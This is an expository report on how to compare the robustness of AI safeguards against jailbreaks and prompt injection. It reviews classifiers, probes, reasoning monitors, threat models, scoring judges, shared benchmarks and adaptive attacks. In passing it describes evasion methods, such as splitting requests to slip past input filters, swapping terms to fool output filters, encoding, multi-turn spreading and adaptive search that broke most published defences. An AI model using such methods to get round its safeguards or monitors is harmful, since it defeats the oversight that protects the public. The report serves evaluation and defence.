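# Comparing the adversarial robustness of AI defences under shared threat models

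## Defences, attackers and the terms of a comparison

Large language models can give help that their developers would rather withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Developers therefore train their models to refuse such requests and add further checks. Any such measure is a defence. Its adversarial robustness is how well it holds up when somebody tries to get past it, which may differ greatly from how well it handles ordinary traffic. Testers usually report robustness as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got through, and buyers, regulators and developers want to compare these rates.

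Suppose the makers of defence A report an attack success rate of 2%, and the makers of defence B report 10%. A's makers tried old prompts from the internet once each and counted a success only when the answer amounted to a complete set of instructions. B's makers paid skilled people to attack for a month, picked requests that the model was already somewhat likely to answer, and counted any useful fragment. B could easily be the stronger defence, but the two percentages alone wouldn't show that.

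The number of attempts per request can account for the whole gap between two reported failure rates. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The defence failed on 2% of attempts. If the 20 successes fell on ten different requests, the same defence in the same test also failed on 10% of requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a lower rate for A than for B (2 against 10) supports the claim that A is safer only if both rates are sound estimates of comparable quantities. The rates come from two sets of tests, but the claim is about attacks nobody has tried yet.

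### One request through a defended service

Suppose someone sends an innocent-looking request for how to make a toxin to a hosted model, which users can reach only through its developer's service. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, first scores the text for harm, and the service refuses anything that scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier scores only the user's text, so a request split into scattered, harmless-looking pieces may pass. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attackers doing this to an earlier generation of classifiers at the AI developer Anthropic.

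The message then reaches the main model, whose developer has trained it to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. If the model starts to comply, further checks can act while it is still writing. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system based on this principle for higher-risk uses. When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it pauses the text on its way to the user, a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the service then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

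Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI runs one on Astra, but it checks whether the model oversteps its user's instructions, not whether the user is misusing the model. The monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

The output classifier comes last and checks the answer itself. Its weakness is the opposite of the input classifier's, because an answer may look harmless without the question if the user has persuaded the model to swap chemical names for innocent words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt as the text appears. To save money, they later put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, so that the expensive one examined only about a tenth of the traffic. Real services combine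 these parts in different ways and orders.

Some safeguards work outside the single exchange. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* classifies everything described so far as system safeguards. It adds access safeguards, which keep dangerous people off the service, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective over time. A tester who sends thousands of attacks from an approved account does not learn how quickly the developer would have banned a real attacker.

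A vendor that handles only text cannot build every layer of defence. It can sell an input classifier, an output classifier or, if its customer passes along both sides of the conversation, an exchange classifier. It cannot retrain someone else's hosted model or attach a probe to it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, explains that defences that work during the model's processing depend on internal features or on gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the computation would alter another. The vendor can monitor the model's reasoning only as far as the developer releases it. Even the developer's own probes do not carry over from one product to the next, and OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

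Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and build probes for them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did this for the small model Vicuna-7B. But whoever runs such a model can also leave the probes out.

### What a threat model specifies

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In a usable threat model, all four are concrete. For example, the attacker might be a person without laboratory training who wants a working protocol for a known pathogen, knows what the developer has published about its defences, can use the public chat product, and has one month and $1,000. If any part changes, the same defence may score differently. OpenAI plans its biological safeguards around both a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one, and a defence that stops the novice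 may not stop the expert. The AI Security Institute asks developers to state, before they collect any evidence, what their safeguards must prevent, by whom, and under what assumptions.

Chouldechova and colleagues formalise a threat model as three components, (s, D, C). The function s takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response truly is the kind of harm at issue, and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over harmful requests that specifies which requests matter and how much. Together, s and D define the attacker's goal. C holds the conditions, including the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. A tester never has s or D itself, and instead uses a judge in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D, either of which may be a poor substitute.

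For access, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use three levels:

- Full internals ("white box"). The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients.
- Output probabilities. The attacker can send any input and gets back the scores that the model gives to possible tokens or labels, but has no view of the inside.
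- Generated text only. The attacker gets the finished text, or a bare label, and nothing else.

At each successive level, the attacker learns less about how close a failed prompt came to working. An attacker with gradients can work out how to improve the prompt, while one with only scores can still tell whether the last change helped. An attacker who sees only a flat refusal can do neither and has to guess.

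An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to it. An attacker who sees only text may still have read the paper that describes the filter, and Nasr and colleagues follow an old rule of computer security in assuming that the attacker knows the design. Tests of commercial services often fall between the three levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time and the safety monitor's written reasoning, neither of which a real attacker would have.

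The attacker's budget may be measured in queries, computation, money or time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set a generous one because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. That suits a researcher deciding whether an idea is sound, but a government worried about amateurs might reasonably care more about how much effort an attack takes.

### How testers attack and keep score

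A static attack is one that the tester fixes before the test, such as a file of 500 saved prompts sent unchanged to every defence. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts even a multi-turn conversation as static if the follow-up message is the same whatever the model answers.

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. For example, an attacker who learns that a filter reacts to certain vocabulary rewrites the request without it. Nasr and colleagues argue that a general-purpose search algorithm may use feedback from thousands of queries and still be a weak test if nobody has fitted it to the defence. They tested two defences that rely on careful prompting, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and measured success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks.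 With their own adaptive search, the rate for both rose above 95%.

An attack success rate depends on its denominator. The single test described earlier gave 2% when counted by attempts (20 successes in 1,000) and 10% when counted by requests (ten answered out of 100). The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a success. A crude judge searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Timm and colleagues built a stricter judge from three automated scorers, which rate how far the response complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three. Judges make mistakes, and two judges can give different rates for the same set of responses.

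A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across most of a domain. For example, an attacker might be able to insert nearly any question about explosives into a single template. Studies set different thresholds for "most". Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions in a domain, whereas Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. A jailbreak that works on 60% of requests is therefore universal only under the first definition, and a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the threshold. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth by degree instead of using a cut-off.

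A false refusal is the opposite error, in which the service blocks a harmless request, such as a nurse asking what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5, meaning that it blocks some mostly harmless requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It made this margin wider than for earlier models. A defence that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of false refusals.

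### When the attacker is not the user

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email. An AI agent that reads the page or email while working for the user then carries out those instructions, making the user a victim or at least a bystander. A successful jailbreak usually produces dangerous text, while a successful injection usually leads to an action the user never asked for, such as sending private files to a stranger.

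A defence against jailbreaks may be irrelevant to prompt injections, and vice versa. Spotlighting, for example, marks which text the model should trust and which it should not, so it does not help when the attacker is the trusted user. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injections, on different benchmarks, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

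The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. OpenAI calls it "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the instructions arrive in third-party content. This report uses the term only for the indirect kind, so anyone comparing two published "prompt injection" rates has to check whether the attacker was the user or a third party.

### Three objects of comparison

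Two testers can agree on all of this and still be testing different things. While attacking its own GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak and ran it on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the service's blocking switched off, the attacker's success rate was 83.0%. Against the whole service it was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was 0%. The attack was the same each time. (The zero is for an attack that OpenAI had already found and worked against. The AI Security Institute, by OpenAI's account, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing up to the launch.)

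The smallest object to test is a classifier alone. The tester runs it over labelled examples and counts how many harmful ones it flags and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Such tests need few resources, are repeatable, and suit a vendor that has no model of its own. They leave out what the main model would have done, so a miss counts against the classifier even where the model would have refused. A classifier can also score well on ordinary text and still fail under attack. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, one of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested would score the harmful one higher about 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts that their attack had optimised, because the attack pushed their scores into the harmless range.

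A comparison can also test a whole set of defences around one model. The tester keeps the model fixed and changes the defences, so that any difference in the results comes from them. In practice the model sometimes changes too. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their exchange classifier with the older design, the two systems protected different Claude models. They argue that this matters little, because earlier work had found that the classifiers were the main source of robustness.

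It is tempting to skip the combined test and multiply. If each of two layers lets through 10% of attacks, then together they should let through 1%. That holds only if they fail independently. For two layers that examine the same input, with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their failures, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint failure rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. Even this formula assumes that the layers work in parallel on the same prompt. In a real stack, an early layer may alter what a later one receives, and an attacker can search for a prompt that defeats the whole stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven defences, their estimate based on single layers was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough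 to tell. Their estimate for false refusals was also too low, at 60% compared with 83% for the assembled stack.

The largest object of comparison is a whole service. Timm and colleagues drew on one pool of 1,500 attack variants to test the flagship models of four companies through their public interfaces, with whatever defences each company had in place. This kind of test comes closest to the situation of an attacker who tries several services to find a model that will comply. It cannot show which layer of defence stopped an attack, and a developer may change a layer the week after the test. The results also do not carry over to open-weight models, because an attacker who downloads one faces only its safety training and can tamper with that too.

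## The case for giving every defence the same attacks

FAR.AI could put four companies' services on one scale because it wrote the test itself, whereas the companies' own reports do not allow this comparison. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with the one before it. Those comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is better defended than a competitor's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the governance research group GovAI, likewise finds "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

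Supporters of a shared baseline want to compare defences as in an ordinary experiment, where everything stays fixed except the thing under study. If two defences face the same attacks, with the same harmful requests, settings and judge, then any difference between their attack success rates must come from the defences or from chance, and a tester can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

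Developers who choose their own tests can choose ones that make their defence look strong. A company might try its filter on five sets of attacks, measure attack success rates between 1% and 40%, and publish only the 1% without saying anything false. This problem can arise even without bad faith, because engineers test for the attacks they have thought of, which are mostly the ones they built the defence to stop. An outsider's list is more likely to include attacks they missed.

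Sharing a judge also makes the judge's mistakes less harmful. Suppose a judge misses one successful attack in five. Two defences with true rates of 40% and 10% will then score 32% and 8%, so the order and the ratio both survive. If each developer used its own judge, nobody could say how much of the gap came from the judges. (The argument needs the judge to miss successes at about the same rate for both defences, which a tester has to check.)

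Using a fixed set of attacks also makes a test reproducible. Anyone who has the saved attacks can run them again, which isn't possible with a month of improvisation by skilled people. A fixed test can reveal unannounced changes by developers, too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. SecureBio could not have drawn that conclusion if it had kept changing the questions.

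Attackers can choose among services, so a government that wants to know how easily people can get dangerous help has to find the weakest service available. It can't do that with figures from tests that differ by company.

### From lists of requests to grids

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were early attempts at a shared baseline. HarmBench ran 18 attacks against 33 models, according to *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and supplied a common set of harmful requests and judges. JailbreakBench gathered adversarial prompts into one public repository. Researchers could then test a new attack without writing their own harmful requests, and readers could compare attacks on the same requests. Defences received less attention. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmBench as broad in its coverage of models but shallow on defences.

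HarmBench is no longer the leading test, but in November 2025 its requests were still part of HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. The scores collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) run from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. On HarmBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40. On the other four tests in the set, every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00. Grok-4's average was therefore still 0.84, and a buyer who read only the average would have missed its low score on HarmBench, the one test that clearly separated the models.

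Newer projects test many attacks against many defences and record the results in a separate grid for each model. Each row is a defence, each column is an attack, and each cell holds the attack's success rate against that defence. Readers can see what a defence contributes by comparing the cells in a column, where only the defence changes.

PandaBench, built by Shen and colleagues, covers the widest range of models of these benchmarks. It includes 49 models and 19 attacks. The software has 12 defences, and the published results cover nine of them. Some attacks and defences need a helper model, for instance to rewrite a prompt, and Shen and colleagues used the same small Llama model for all of them. Otherwise a defence might have looked strong only because its helper was more capable. They counted an attack as successful only when the judge gave the response the top mark of 10.

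The table gives each defence's mean attack success rate across all models and attacks, followed by the rates for two of the attacks. One attack searches at random for text that weakens the model's refusal, and the other only rewords the request.

| Defence | What it does | All attacks | Random search | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the user's prompt | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Semantic SmoothLLM | Tries several rewordings of the prompt | 5% | 5% | 16% |
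| SelfDefense | Has a model check the answer for harm | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| GoalPriority | Tells the model to put safety before helpfulness | 6% | 28% | 6% |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety reminder to the instructions | 6% | 26% | 9% |
| SmoothLLM | Tries several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt | 9% | 25% | 13% |
| ICL | Shows the model examples of safe behaviour | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| RPO | Adds protective text found by optimisation | 11% | 38% | 17% |
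| PerplexityFilter | Blocks text that looks improbable to a language model | 12% | 35% | 16% |
| No defence | | 12% | 35% | 20% |

Paraphrasing ranks first overall, but the order depends on the attack. Against random search, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, while GoalPriority reduced it only to 28%. Against rewording, the success rate was 6% with GoalPriority and 15% with paraphrasing. This is probably because paraphrasing destroys an oddly worded string but leaves a fluent request mostly unchanged.

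The results for PerplexityFilter show how much the choice of attacks matters. Averaged over all the attacks, it did no better than no defence. But against an attack that uses gradients to build strings of near-gibberish, it cut the success rate from 4% to 0%, which no other defence managed. A benchmark made up mostly of gibberish attacks would have ranked it near the top. Whoever chooses the shared attacks therefore partly determines which defence ranks first, and this is a real difficulty for the whole approach. Supporters can reply that the full grid is public, so a reader who cares about different attacks can average different columns.

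The ranking of defences also depends on which models are tested. Without any added defence, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded so rarely that the rate rounds to 0%. That leaves defences almost no room to improve, so the model is useless for ranking them. On the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, the average success rate was 39% with no defence and 13% with paraphrasing. PandaBench's ranking therefore mainly reflects the weaker models in its list.

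Security Cube has fewer entries and more measurements. It comes from *SoK* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (a different survey from the one on guardrails, although both titles begin with the same abbreviation). They tested five defences against 13 attacks on two small open-weight models, and scored each defence by the share of successful attacks it removed:

defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the attack success rate on the bare model and α_d is the rate with the defence in place. A defence that brings attacks down from 80% to 20% scores 75%. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the defences scored as follows.

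| Defence | What it does | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies prompts from a model's internal states | 88% | 92% |
| CircuitBreaker | Retrains the model to resist harmful requests | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard | Screens the prompt with a safety classifier | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | Has a second model rewrite the answer | 45% | 39% |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety reminder to the instructions | 31% | 91% |

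SelfReminder is last on Mistral and a close second on Llama. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mistral has weaker safety training, so a reminder has less effect. If that is right, a vendor could make a reminder-based defence look excellent or nearly worthless just by choosing which model to test it on, and results from two vendors who used different models would not be comparable.

Another weakness of averages is that an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Hidden State Guard blocked most attacks almost completely, but on Mistral it removed only 32% of the successes of one attack that spreads the request over several turns. That attack had worked on the bare model about 76% of the time, so it would still work about 52% of the time. By the same calculation, the attack CircuitBreaker handles worst would work roughly 43% of the time. Hidden State Guard is therefore the better defence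 for Mistral on average, but CircuitBreaker is better against the strongest attack available.

Both grids use public harmful requests, so a developer could have trained its model on them. Xu and colleagues, who took their requests from HarmBench, ran two extra experiments to test whether newer models scored better because of such training. They concluded that this could not fully explain the better scores.

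Chen and colleagues built an even larger collection, with 19 attacks and 29 defences, and tested the defences on the model Vicuna-7B. They took their requests partly from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and removed any that leading models did not consistently refuse. Paraphrasing, which ranked first in PandaBench, did poorly. Among the best was a method that shows the model examples of safe behaviour, much like the one that came seventh of nine in PandaBench. The two projects used different models, requests, judges and software, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. I would not rely much on either ranking alone.

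Together, they do show that a baseline is common only to the defences tested under it, and that rates from different grids are not directly comparable.

### How FAR.AI built a baseline for whole services

The grids compare defences that a researcher can install on a model. A baseline for commercial services has to work through the public interface. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the most fully documented example of such a baseline.

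Timm and colleagues began with the requests, which they wanted to be harmful in themselves. Someone who asks how to get a gun to attack a crowd can leave out the attack, and the remaining question has many innocent uses. A test full of such requests would mostly measure how models react to a stated motive. Half of the dataset, 180 requests, therefore asks for technical content that has little or no legitimate use in the form requested. These requests cover five domains, each with six subdomains of six requests: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

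The team wrote a short description and two examples for each subdomain, and had a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generate 15 candidate requests. The same model then removed filler and statements of intent. Three other open-weight models rated the candidates, because proprietary models often refused. The team picked six per subdomain and sent each one to two outside specialists, who judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its substance. The team revised requests that failed any of these tests. The specialists agreed less often in chemistry and explosives, probably because the same materials and procedures are used in industry and teaching.

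The other 180 requests make their harmful purpose plain. A model generated most of these too, partly from an earlier dataset. No specialists reviewed them, so "expert-reviewed" applies to half of the 360 requests.

Before testing any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues checked that the four main models classed the requests as harmful and refused them when asked directly. Each model labelled every request as harmful or harmless, with a refusal to answer counted as "harmful". Of the 1,440 labels, 1,439 were "harmful". The team also put each request to each model ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the blunt requests. So when a model complied in the later tests, the jailbreak was nearly always the reason.

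For the attacks, the team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They sort them by function:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request inside some framing
- 21 additions, which strengthen an attack without carrying the request, such as an appeal to false authority
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, for example by encoding it
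- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

Companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate online, so the team wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Each attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, far too many to run.

The team drew 1,000 attacks at random. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500 by hand. Both pools spread their attacks about evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the expert could not rely on a single favourite. Still, the expert's pool depends on one person's judgement, and another expert might have done better or worse.

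Running all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues used three stages instead, and treated each domain separately:

1. Every attack carries eight requests per domain. It goes on to the next stage for that model and domain if it succeeds with at least four.
2. The surviving attacks carry 24 different requests from the domain and have to succeed with at least half.
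3. The attacks that remain carry all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeds with at least 75% of them, which means 54, counts as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and is deliberately easy to pass. If each request is an independent trial, an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing this stage. One that works on 25% has about an 11% chance of passing, but the later stages should reject it. The final threshold is 54 of 72 requests, half of them technical and half blunt, so even an attack that succeeds on every technical request must also succeed on 18 blunt ones.

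As of the week of July 13, 2026, the test had found these numbers of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size, so the raw counts understate the expert's effect. The share of attacks that were universal rose from about 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same. FAR.AI also uses the random results to estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, and its estimates differ by more than a hundredfold between models.

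Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with up to about 0.3% of combinations working. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be some 300,000 working jailbreaks. This estimate is very rough, because the draws were spread evenly across core strategies rather than across all combinations, but it shows how little of the space the test could cover. The expert's 500 failed attempts are better evidence, at least about the combinations a skilled person would try first.

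Results by domain are more informative than the totals. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology against any of the four models, including the two weak ones. Ten expert-chosen jailbreaks had worked in biology on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse. FAR.AI's announcement describes a cheap attack on Grok 4.5 that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested", which is hard to reconcile with the technical report's finding on biology.

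Another of the team's measurements may explain why biology was different. When they sent the requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of the biological ones before the model produced anything, and almost none in any other domain. Grok's service rejected over 80% in biology and far fewer elsewhere. The two weak services therefore held up in the domain where they had a working outer filter. This doesn't prove that the filter made the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack although its service rejected hardly any chemical requests at that stage, so other layers can also stop attacks. But the pattern fits FAR.AI's view that the weak services could be repaired with methods their competitors already use.

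### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, now in version 1.0. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The techniques and the defences against them are mostly public, and more than one developer already uses these defences in its products, so a developer that fails the standard can't claim that the problem is unsolved.

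Passing the standard is much weaker evidence than failing it, as FAR.AI openly acknowledges, because the standard leaves out whole families of attack and all other kinds of harm. It is closer to a minimum requirement for deployment than to a ranking, and a defence that meets it may still fail in use.

Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to reach the standard, including monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activations, separate filters on input and output, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public purchasing, or use it to decide which models and domains to test more closely.

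Developers might train their models to resist the 67 techniques and little else. For a minimum standard, that is partly the purpose. Timm and colleagues say that their method could generate millions of attacks as data for building safeguards, and a model that has learned to resist common attacks is safer than one that hasn't. But it would be a problem for the ranking, because a high place might reflect familiarity with the test. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which helps only if the revisions come faster than developers can train against them.

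A more awkward gap is that all 360 requests are harmful, so the test cannot measure false refusals.

### Two other designs

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, measures each model against itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. They first send a model hazardous prompts with no attack and record the share of responses that violate no safety rule. Then they wrap prompts in publicly known jailbreaks and measure again with the same judge. The resilience gap is the difference:

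resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

The subtraction separates a model's tendency to answer harmful questions without a jailbreak from its vulnerability to jailbreaks. A single attack success rate combines the two.

The gap between a model's scores with and without an attack can mislead on its own. Suppose model A gives safe responses 98% of the time without an attack and 88% under attack, while model B drops from 70% to 65%. B has the smaller gap, 5 points to A's 10, but under attack it responds unsafely 35% of the time, compared with 12% for A. Goel and colleagues report a grade for each condition along with the gap, and a buyer needs all three.

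Version 0.5 was a trial of the method. It covered only open-weight models and did not name them, so it does not rank products. Its text prompts came from the practice set that MLCommons gives developers, rather than the official set, which MLCommons withholds to discourage overfitting. MLCommons planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026.

The security company Gray Swan has gone furthest in keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, each covering 54 models, and measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The company finds attacks through public competitions that have paid more than $1 million in prizes. It published these results for new models in November 2026.

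| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models come out ahead of Google's here, as they did in FAR.AI's July test of earlier models, but the two sets of numbers otherwise have little in common. FAR.AI counts attacks that work on most of a domain, while Gray Swan counts individual breaks, so a model could have a rate of 1.4% on one scale and zero on the other without contradiction. A low rate per attempt can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per try would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be much lower if the breaks cluster on a few requests.

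Keeping a test private stops developers from training on it, but nobody outside Gray Swan can then rerun the test or look for badly written items, so readers have to trust the company. Some of the developers the company grades are also its customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training for models. The tracker has a published independence policy, and there's no sign that the business has affected the results, but a common test was supposed to free readers from relying on interested parties. FAR.AI compromises by publishing its method and overall results, and giving the unredacted report only to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it.

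### What fixed attacks leave out

All the attacks in FAR.AI's test are static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a working prompt by trying one, reading the response and adjusting, even though they consider such methods especially effective against the best-defended models. They did so because these searches are affordable for a handful of requests, but not for hundreds across many attacks. Given this omission, they say that this version of the standard describes only a minimal level of resistance.

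The limitation affects the four models unequally. The test found working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a stronger test could not overturn those findings. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found only that one collection of fixed attacks failed. These two models are tied at zero, but they could still differ a great deal against an attacker who learns from each refusal.

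## The case for an attacker who adapts to each defence

When two services tie at zero against fixed attacks, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, a tester needs an attacker who studies each one and changes the attack when it fails to tell them apart. Many security researchers go further and regard a defence as untested until somebody who understands it has seriously tried to break it.

The argument for an attacker who adapts to each defence goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and an army can change a key in minutes but can't quickly replace a design. Cryptographers still follow this rule. They call a cipher secure only if no attacker with a feasible amount of computation can break it, even after reading the specification.

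AI developers are in a similar position. They describe many of their defences in papers and system cards, and an attacker can learn more by sending prompts and watching which ones the service blocks. Most AI defences also have no equivalent of a key that the developer can change. If an attacker works out how a filter decides what to block, the developer may have to retrain it.

By this standard, giving two defences the same attacks can be an unequal test. Trying the same lockpicks on a pin lock and a combination lock tests only the pin lock. Saved jailbreaks have the same problem, because people wrote them to get past earlier defences. An attacker who knew that a service used PandaBench's perplexity filter, for example, would avoid the near-gibberish it catches.

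### The precedent of image classifiers

The same problem arose earlier with defences for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong label. Through the 2010s, researchers published many defences against them, and others regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, so knowing to test a defence this way was evidently not enough to test it well.

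AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published the same year, was meant to make a strong attacker into a standard tool. It runs several different attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used AutoAttack to rank defences. The altered images differed from one defence to the next, but AutoAttack found them by the same procedure. A standard procedure can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so RobustBench restricted which kinds of defence could enter and took account of stronger attacks that other people found.

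This worked for images because algorithms that need little computation find adversarial images better than people do. Text is harder because an algorithm can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel's brightness, and a small change of wording may alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise about 20 tokens of text, and skilled people still routinely do better by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues thought that, as of 2025, no automatic attack on language models was as dependable as the ones for images.

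### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

Nasr and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025, and it appeared at the security conference USENIX Security in 2026. They took 12 published defences and chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. They had four kinds of attacker to choose from:

- a gradient method, which needs access to the model's internals
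- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress
- a search method, which keeps the most promising attacks and has a language model vary them
- people, in an online contest with more than 500 participants

All four attacks work in a loop. The attacker proposes attempts, scores them, keeps the best and uses the results to decide what to try next. None of these ideas was new, and the team's contribution was mainly to apply them patiently to each defence. They also checked the successes by hand, because an attack can trick an automatic judge into counting it as a success.

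Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Type | Defence | What it does | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
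| Prompting | RPO | Adds protective text found by optimisation | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model to resist harmful requests | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
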